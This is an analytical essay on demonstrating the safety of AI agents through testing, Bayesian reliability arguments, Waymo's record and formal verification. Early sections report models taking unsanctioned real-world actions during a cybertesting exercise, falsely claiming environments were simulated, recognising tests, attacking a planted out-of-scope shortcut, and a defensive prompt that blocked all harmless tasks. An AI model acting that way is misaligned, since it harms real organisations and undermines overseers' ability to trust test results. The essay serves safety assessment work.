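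A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, before acting out of bounds, models from developers other than OpenAI had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated. It is therefore hard to dismiss a model's bad behaviour in a test just because the test was obviously a simulation.

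### Attackers and the meaning of zero

The failure probability p depends on the operational profile, which an attacker can change by choosing the situations the agent faces. If an agent mishandles one message in a billion, ordinary users may never send that message, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly. The failure probability for that attacker's messages is then nearly 1 instead of 10⁻⁹, even though the agent has not changed.

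Attackers can also keep trying. In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection, where somebody plants instructions in text that the agent will read, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. On a separate set of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so results on a fixed set of attacks may be a poor guide to how well an agent will resist later ones.

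A result of zero violations should be interpreted with particular care, because the same model may commit violations in a different test. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut outside the permitted target. Astra never attacked the shortcut, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI says this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary, because the test involved only two planted services. In a different exercise, AISI recorded 60 violations by Astra in 499 runs.

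Two defences can also stop every attack in a test for different reasons. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared a prompt that told an agent to ignore instructions in outside text with a gate that blocked risky actions unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation. Neither let an attack through in seven rounds of increasingly adapted attempts. The attacks led the model to propose the forbidden action in 83% of cases with the gate in place, but the gate still blocked it. The prompt worked only as long as the model kept refusing, and it also stopped the agent from completing any of the 20 harmless tasks.

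Yin's rounds had only 30 cases each. By the rule of three, 30 cases without a successful attack can rule out an attack success rate above about 10%, but not a lower one. Confidence in the gate comes from its design, and is justified only to the extent that the confirmation records are genuine. Yin cites an earlier gate of this kind that blocked every attack when its records were intact, but let 8.8% through when a tenth of the confirmations were forged.

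Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, and that no finite set of tests can show this for a general-purpose system. Testing can still support a claim about the rate of accidental failures, if the claim excludes deliberate attacks and other evidence covers those attacks.

### Real traffic, staged release and narrower claims

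Testers can reduce several of these problems by taking their tests from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending while another model simulated the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The gap was slightly larger among tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, so it was not caused by models saying they were being tested.

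The replays were also fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real ending from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it could not tell them apart). But Astra still mentioned being tested far more often than models had in the original traffic. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use, since outside customers ask for different things. Replays also can't contain requests that users will make only once a more capable agent exists.

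A staged release tests the agent in real use, so the model has no artificial test to recognise. OpenAI restricted Astra to limited internal use before giving more staff access to it as a coding agent, with monitoring that alerts people who can stop its work. An agent meant for a million tasks a day could start with 1% of them. If its true failure probability were 10⁻⁴ per task, there would be about one dangerous failure a day at this stage instead of 100. Thirty days without a dangerous failure, or 300,000 tasks, would support a limit of 10⁻⁵ per task, and supporting the SIL 1 limit for 15-minute tasks would take 120 such days. However, the early users have to resemble the later ones for these results to carry over, and attackers may wait until the agent is used widely enough to be worth attacking.

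Developers can also limit their safety claim to uses whose conditions they can list. For automatic train operation, Wiesbrock describes how engineers can list the conditions a train will meet, such as weather, track, signals and people, and estimate how often each occurs. The engineers write the links between conditions as functions, for example that summer days tend to be warmer, and an algorithm completes the joint distribution. Test cases drawn from this distribution occur in realistic proportions. This is feasible for a railway, but nobody could write such a list for an assistant that accepts any request.

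The database agent could come close to meeting the conditions if its job were narrow enough. The company could fix the model version and the prompt, take requests only through a form with set fields, clear the agent's memory after each task, and compare the values in the database as well as the number of rows. Tasks would still share one live database, so the company would need to show that earlier changes do not make later failures more likely. The records may also contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's comment, which an attacker could use to manipulate the agent. The claim would have to either exclude deliberate attacks or cover them with a check that the agent cannot influence.

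## How far can earlier evidence and years of operation reduce the testing?

Before the first test, assessors have usually seen a system's design, the developers' checks and the record of earlier products. Direct testing ignores this evidence, which ought to inform the assessment. But a strong enough prior opinion can replace any amount of testing, so assessors need a way to use the evidence without being too optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, which was designed for this purpose, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can support, then calculates the worst conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

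### 90% sure, with 1,000 clean demands

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a shutdown device contains no dangerous fault, and has no view on how often such a fault would make it fail. The device then handles 1,000 demands without failing. The assessor wants to know the chance that it fails on the next demand.

Let P be the prior probability that the device is fault-free, and q its probability of failure on demand if it is not. After n clean demands, Bayes' theorem gives

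P(failure on the next demand) = (1 − P) · q · (1 − q)ⁿ / [P + (1 − P) · (1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor doesn't know q, so the method uses the value that makes the answer worst. A device with a large q would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and one with a tiny q would do little harm. The worst value lies in between, close to 1/n. Here it is about 0.00104, and a device that bad has a 35% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The result is

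0.1 × 0.00104 × 0.354 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.354) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) proves that spreading the belief over many values of q cannot give a worse answer than the worst single value. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior, treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gets 1/(n + 2), or about 10⁻³. The 90% belief therefore improves on that result about 25-fold.

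A figure of 4 × 10⁻⁵ falls in the SIL 4 band on the demand scale, but it is an average over the assessor's uncertainty. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), who introduced the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, warn that the worst case for one question is generally not the worst case for another. A regulator might ask, for example, how confident the assessor is that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴. The worst q for that question is just above 10⁻⁴. A device with that q passes 1,000 tests 90% of the time, so the tests raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 91%.

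For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the number of clean demands is

n ≈ ln(19 · (1 − P) / P) / p

| Prior belief that the system is fault-free | Clean demands for 95% confidence | For p = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1/p | 51,000 |
| 50% | 2.9/p | 29,000 |
| 90% | 0.75/p | 7,500 |
| Direct testing, no prior belief | 3.0/p | 30,000 |

An assessor who is 90% sure can skip three-quarters of the testing. One who is less than about 49% sure needs more tests than the direct method requires, because a calculation that includes the assessor's belief also includes their doubt.

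The prior belief helps most with long-term predictions. With no favourable prior evidence, a long run without failure gives only an even chance of another run of the same length. Under Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, that chance is at least 83% if the assessor was initially 50% sure that the system was fault-free, and at least 97% if the assessor was 90% sure. Because a fault-free system stays fault-free, the chance of surviving a period of any length is never less than the assessor's initial probability that the system is fault-free.

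They also warn against a prior that only looks cautious. An assessor might assume that a faulty device is equally likely to have any failure probability from 0 to 1, so it would fail half the time on average. This assumption is pessimistic before testing, but a few demands without a failure rule out nearly all the high probabilities. In the worked example, the result drops to about 10⁻⁷, roughly 350 times lower than the true worst case.

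### What could justify the 90%?

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of evidence that a product is fault-free. The organisation may have used the same process to build a series of similar products that proved fault-free, or its checks may be known to catch a high percentage of faults. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, develops the first idea using the operating record of earlier systems. By Laplace's rule, a simple and not especially cautious way to learn from a record, eight fault-free predecessors in a row would justify a 90% belief that the ninth product is fault-free. But nobody can observe that a product is fault-free, since a long operating record shows only that any remaining faults are rarely triggered.

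Both kinds of evidence suit small programs with a simple job. A learned agent has neither a design that engineers can check line by line nor a series of flawless predecessors. Current models often did harm in the incidents that Wang and colleagues replicated, so an assessor should start with P close to zero for hazards like those. Salako and Zhao (2022) similarly say in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that self-driving software cannot be expected to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

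A 90% belief that a system is fault-free is easier to defend for a simple safeguard around the agent, such as a permission system that denies it the deletion command. The permission system may have other bugs and still count as fault-free, because the term covers only faults that violate the safety requirement. The evidence then supports a claim about the permission system only, and the agent may still be unreliable.

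One dangerous failure also reduces the probability that the system is fault-free to zero. Since the assessor had no view on q, the worst case then becomes a system that always fails. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is right, because when a product with a reputation for perfection fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the cause.

### When "fault-free" becomes "fails at most this often"

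Developers of learned agents might prefer to claim that an agent fails at most once in a given number of tasks. The protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station originally had to meet a similar limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. After a review of the whole plant's safety, the regulators accepted one in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues report that, at one stage, the assessors' reasoning seemed to be that people who were reasonably confident of one in 10,000 could safely treat one in 1,000 as the true value.

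Without test results, this reasoning requires very high confidence. Suppose an assessor believes with confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y. In the worst case, the system always fails if that belief is wrong, so the probability of failure on the next demand is x + y − xy. To support a failure probability of 10⁻³ with a belief that it is at most 10⁻⁴, the assessor must be 99.91% confident in that belief.

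Testing quickly removes most of this pessimism. If an assessor is 90% sure that the failure probability is at most y, the worst-case failure probability after n demands without a failure is roughly y + 0.04/n.

| Clean demands | Fault-free (y = 0) | At most 10⁻⁶ | At most 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

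If y is small enough, the claim "almost never fails" works about as well as the claim "fault-free" for the first few thousand demands. But the worst case never falls below y, however long the tests go on. The method assigns all the assessor's favourable belief to y, because the assessor has not claimed anything better.

This is a serious limit for the database agent. With 15-minute tasks, SIL 1 allows at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per task. If an assessor can defend only the belief that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ per task, even a billion clean tasks would not demonstrate SIL 1 by this method. Direct testing would demonstrate it after 1.2 million. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the assessor could add a second, smaller belief in a much lower failure probability, but they concede that experts are very poor at judging such extremes.

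### Self-driving cars: 275 million miles or 69 million

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of trying to establish a learned agent's safety from its operation. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse would take 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

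*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) repeats the calculation with prior evidence that the developers have met an engineering goal of one death in about nine billion miles, a hundred times better than human drivers. If that evidence makes an assessor 90% confident that the goal has been met, the cars need only 69 million fatality-free miles to show that they are no worse than human drivers, but if the assessor is 10% confident, the cars need 476 million.

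The 90% is based mainly on the car's structure. Zhao and colleagues imagine a learned driving system backed by simpler safety channels that engineers can verify by ordinary means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The evidence therefore comes largely from parts that are not learned, as with the database agent's permission system.

After one death, their formula raises the requirement for matching human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Their assessor also accepts that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and other hardware sometimes fail. After a death, the worst case assumes that a car meeting the goal would be almost that safe, so the death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. With a uniform prior, one death raises the requirement only from 275 million miles to about 435 million, so the assessor's strong belief reduces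 the testing needed if there are no deaths but increases it after one.

Zhao and colleagues also ask how much earlier miles count as evidence after a software update or a move to another city. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has confidence φ that version B is no worse.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further fatality-free miles B needs |
|---|---|
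| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

In the last row, B needs more miles than A did, even though the assessor thinks B is probably at least as safe. This is because the assessor believed directly that A met the engineering goal, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. An assessor with direct evidence about B should use that too. For language models, even 80% may be too high, since an upgrade can make some behaviour worse, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5.

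### Waymo's record

The largest operating record belongs to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026: 81 million in Phoenix, 67 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 52 million in Los Angeles, 16 million in Austin and 5 million in Atlanta. Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the total had reached 271 million by September.

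Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. Readers can calculate approximate counts from the reductions it publishes. The table adds results from a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

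| Outcome | Miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 220 million | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 271 million | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Crashes in the IIHS study | 50 million | 203 | 64 | 68% | 60% to 76% |

The intervals allow only for chance variation in Waymo's own count and treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater. Crashes that deployed an airbag were also down 82%, and Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In September, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. Chance does not plausibly explain differences this large.

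Critics mostly question the comparison with human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the IIHS result. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

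Waymo's method addresses part of this. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, so it does not compare city driving with motorway driving. Federal authorities receive its crash reports, and its research, which includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has passed peer review. The company also leaves out cities where it has driven too little, as Waymo (2025) did with Atlanta and Mountain View. Atlanta entered the comparison only in June 2026. The result still applies only to the roads that the cars use. Austin is hard to judge alone, because at the average human rate the 16 million miles driven there would produce only about four serious crashes.

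The mileage does not yet support a separate claim about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, the fleet would be about four million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Waymo's headline result combines deaths with serious injuries and includes crashes that other people caused. If one death is counted against the fleet, the requirement is 435 million miles with a uniform prior. Waymo added about 50 million miles between its June and September reports, and at that rate it would reach 435 million in about ten months. Reaching 1.6 billion would take more than six years.

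The injury record makes a lower death rate likely, especially because the reduction is larger for serious crashes than for injuries in general. But this is an inference from common crashes to rare ones. A fault that appears only in heavy fog, for example, might cause few injuries overall and still account for most deaths. A claim about deaths would also need a human death rate for the streets Waymo uses, because the national rate covers every kind of road.

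This record can be roughly converted to a SIL band by assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour, which makes 220 million miles equal to 11 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time give a 95% upper limit on the crash rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. The human rate on the same streets, about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, is in the SIL 1 band. Waymo has no SIL, because a whole car is not one safety function and other drivers were probably at fault in some of these crashes. Still, one of the most successful learned agents has driven more than 200 million miles, and its record supports a figure only in the second-lowest band.

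### When clean tests start to lower confidence

All these calculations assume that each test or mile is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao allow for doubt about this assumption with a model that has two unknowns, the probability x of failure on any given test and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of a clean series is 1 − x however long it is, and a million clean tests provide no more evidence than one.

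Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a device is fault-free but gives a 5% chance to this kind of clustering. Let φ stand for that chance and b for the claimed limit on the failure probability. In the worst case, confidence in the limit can never rise above

P / (P + (1 − b) · φ)

which is 94.7% here. A regulator who insists on 95% would never be satisfied by clean tests alone.

For a system that is very reliable but not perfect, a long enough run of clean tests lowers the confidence an assessor can claim. In another of their examples, an assessor is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it is within the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁴. With a 5% doubt about clustering, the worst-case confidence is about 90% after 30,000 clean demands but only 43% after 300,000. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should have failed about three times by then, so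 a longer clean record makes it more likely that something is wrong with the testing. The tests may be too easy, the oracle may be missing failures, or a language model may have recognised the tests.

Salako and Zhao find cases in which an assessor who has seen a few isolated failures can justify more confidence than one who has seen none, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. However, each failure still adds a great deal to the testing required.

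Salako and Zhao (2022) study systems with no observed failures in a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They conclude that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. This matters for a developer who runs 10,000 copies of an agent on similar tasks.

### Vague beliefs and incomplete logs

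Even a uniform prior contains more information than it seems to. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much this information reduces the testing needed. They kept only how much belief the uniform prior gives to failure probabilities below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. They then searched all priors that match these three figures for the one that gives the worst result.

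With the full uniform prior, Littlewood and Wright's claim of an 82% chance of completing the next 1,000 demands without failure requires 4,602 failure-free demands. With only the three figures, it requires 51,882. Assuming the exact shape of the prior, which nobody had defended, therefore reduced the testing by about 90%. After one failure, the totals are 9,681 and 56,634.

For this claim, if the assessor's beliefs are too vague to say how likely it is that the failure probability is below about 2 × 10⁻⁴, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

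The records may also be too vague. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference until there is a failure. After one failure, an assessor with the vague log needs a finite number of further clean decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and has stated only a lower limit on the total failure probability, may never regain it. In the worst case, a monitor good enough to pass would almost never fail in that way, so the failure is strong evidence against the monitor.

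The assessor with less information is therefore more confident, even though both used worst-case reasoning. Logs of agent incidents can have the same gap if they don't distinguish harmless commands that a safeguard blocked from harmful ones it let through.

Reviewers also have to decide what would have happened without the intervention. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, they must reconstruct the drive without it to learn whether the braking was necessary. They must do the same when an approval check stops the database agent. Salako and Muhammad's calculation assumes that these judgements are correct.

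### What office and coding agents lack

Waymo could build its record because people were already counting the harm from crashes. An injury in a crash is usually noticed within minutes, police and insurers record it, and Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven. Companies that use office agents rarely count either the harm or the tasks. Crashes also range from dented bumpers to deaths, so the common minor ones give early information about the rare severe ones. The company with the database agent could get similar information by logging every unapproved deletion, including those that a backup reversed.

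The human baseline is harder to replace. Waymo can report an 82% reduction because crash rates for ordinary drivers exist for the same cities. To make the same comparison, the database company would need to know how often human administrators delete production records without approval in tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose they did so once in 100,000 tasks. The agent would then need to complete about 300,000 tasks without an unapproved deletion to show at 95% confidence that it is no worse. A large company could collect that many, but the result would show only that the agent is no worse than its own staff, whose failure rate would still be four times what SIL 1 allows for 15-minute tasks.

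A mapped street in Phoenix will also be much the same next month, while an office agent may have new tools, new instructions and a new model by then. A software update can make a car's earlier record less relevant too, but Waymo can add miles on familiar streets after each one. Salako and Muhammad describe a form of staged release that Bishop and others proposed for self-driving cars in 2022. At each stage, developers conservatively estimate the chance of getting through the next short period without a failure, and they expand the release only as the failure-free record grows. Developers could release agents the same way if they kept each version in service long enough to build up a record.

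## Can an agent be proved safe instead of tested?

All the evidence so far comes from running a system and watching what it does. A mathematical proof can cover every case within stated limits, including one that would arise once in a billion hours, so it might replace the years of failure-free running that the upper levels require. How much of that running it could replace depends on what is proved. Engineers can prove that a network never gives a certain output for a certain range of inputs, or that code written by an agent meets a specification. The most ambitious aim is to prove that a whole system will not cause a particular harm in its surroundings.

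### How a solver checks a network

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice for every situation in a table of more than two gigabytes. That might be too much for aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks that fit in three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

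*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver for proving statements such as "if the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never 'clear of conflict'". The solver searches for a counterexample, an input in the stated region that produces the forbidden advice. If it shows that none exists, the statement holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the region. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a wrong answer could still lie between the tested points.

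The search is difficult because each neuron can behave in two ways. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which neurons output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But the 300 neurons in each ACAS Xu network allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A solver avoids most of them by combining rough limits with a few well-chosen splits. Take an invented network with two neurons:

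y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the aim is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term is at most 1, so the rough limit on y is 2, which is too high. Splitting the problem by the sign of x gives a tighter limit. If x is positive, the second term is zero and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is zero and y is again at most 1. This proves the statement, and one split settled both neurons. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled the rest.

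| Statement about the advice | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
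| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. All these statements concern only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left open whether following it prevents collisions.

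### Larger networks and narrow questions

Checking a network is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of hard problems. One of them is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that each turn a 3-SAT puzzle into a small network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows a method that solves every such puzzle in polynomial time, though many practical cases are much easier than the worst ones.

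Progress since 2017 has been considerable. The competition allowed under two minutes for each of 186 ACAS Xu questions, some of which originally took days. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks varied greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Question |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advice right throughout a range of flight situations? |
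| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label stay the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255? |
| Image classifiers (ResNets) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Does the label survive small changes to the image? |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Does the label survive small changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528? |

The winner left only 209 questions unanswered, so it must have answered at least 191 of the 400 about ResNets. For questions this narrow, exact methods can handle networks larger than the limit of a few thousand neurons that Levy and Perl give. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The ones in the competition had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of images correctly. Language models commonly have billions of parameters.

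Even a successful proof may cover too little. One classifier in the competition, trained to make proofs easier, labelled 85% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was both correct and stable for only 60%. It reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for another 14%.

The main obstacle for the warehouse truck is stating the property to be proved, and more computing power would not remove it. A formula can easily require that nearly identical images get the same label. It is much harder to write one for "the truck stops for people", because nobody can define which arrays of pixels show a person crouching beside a shiny pallet. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are physical quantities.

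The competition problem closest to language has the same gap. A separate language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them, for example to detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The proof covers a box around the numbers for one sentence and its known paraphrases. It doesn't cover the language model, and an unexpected paraphrase may fall outside the box.

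The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and found 94 from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Many tools also analyse the network as if it calculated with exact numbers, whereas the real network rounds them. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that another program can check.

### Code that comes with a proof

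The database agent is an easier case. Suppose it has to delete old records. It writes a script to do this and a proof that the script deletes only records on an approved list. A small program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. If the script can delete anything else, no valid proof exists, so the company never runs the script. The agent's error rate then affects how much work gets done but not whether unlisted records are deleted, provided the agent has no other way to change the database.

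Proof can work for conventional software. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, proved components such as the operating-system core seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In *Safeguarded AI*, a British research plan from May 2026, Ammann cites this result but notes that the effort of proving has risen steeply with the size of the system. AI is now reducing that effort. Models can write long proofs, and the checker rejects invalid ones, so nobody has to trust the model. AI also helps to build the verification tools. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to write a network verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

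Even if proofs become easier to produce, they still depend on the right specification. A script could satisfy "delete only records more than seven years old" and still destroy records that a court had told the company to keep. Another could satisfy it while overwriting last week's orders, because overwriting is not deletion. In both cases the company would lose data despite a valid proof.

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models preserved the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time when translating requirements from ordinary English into a formal planning language. Newer models may do better, but a mistranslation is more dangerous than a failed proof because the checker will accept a proof of the wrong statement. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become more common, and part of the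 British programme is developing ways for people to audit them.

AI can help with that audit by criticising a draft or finding cases where two versions give different results. A person who sees the court-ordered records among those cases can correct the specification. The remaining risk comes from cases that neither the person nor the AI thought of.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend proof to what an AI system does in the world. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, because conditions change after release and a deceptive system could behave well only in tests. A "guaranteed safe" system, in their definition, has a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

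| Part | What it provides | Example for the warehouse truck |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings | How the truck brakes, how people may move and what the camera reports |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | The truck never touches a person while moving |
| Verifier | A proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check | A proof that the truck stops in time in every situation the model allows |

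The AI can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs. A world model can range from a learned simulator that nobody can inspect to a set of equations derived from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give.

The model can allow for a range of human behaviour, rather than predict exactly what people will do, as long as the proof holds for the whole range. Suppose the truck travels at 2 metres a second and takes one second and one metre to stop. If the model assumes people can move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second, a truck that brakes whenever someone comes within 4 metres will stop before anyone can reach it. The guarantee fails if somebody cycles past at 6 metres a second. The engineers could allow for cyclists by making the truck brake at 7 metres, but in a busy warehouse it might then hardly move. The proof also assumes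 that the camera sees everyone, which was the truck's original problem.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a model that is both broad enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. One reader commenting on the post calls the claim that such models are feasible "risible". In another comment, a reader asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, which would be needed to prove that an AI will not manipulate its users.

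The dispute is partly about how much the advocates promise. Dickson took them to be promising failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Agustin_Martinez_Suñe replied that the specification may include probabilities of harm, so the aim is to set a limit on the risk rather than eliminate it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least makes them explicit.

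The second reply is the weakest because an AI may predict people well without producing a model that anyone can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues concede a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for human behaviour. The third reply is correct, since testing also assumes an operational profile. Writing an assumption down lets a regulator challenge it, but the assumption may still be false.

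### The British programme changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice that the two sides of this debate discuss. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The original plan, in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and let it operate only within proved limits. It could be used for tasks such as balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade countries to use powerful AI only inside such systems.

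In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million to the tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity the first application. Dalrymple suggested, as one possible goal, a proved firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other critical infrastructure.

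Ammann, who took over as director, also now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely. A call for teams to build and attack proved security software closed on 1 July 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to a failure of the original idea. Even so, the programme has postponed proofs about physical systems, whose surroundings are hard to model, in favour of proofs about software, where specifications are easier to write.

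### The doubt that remains after a proof

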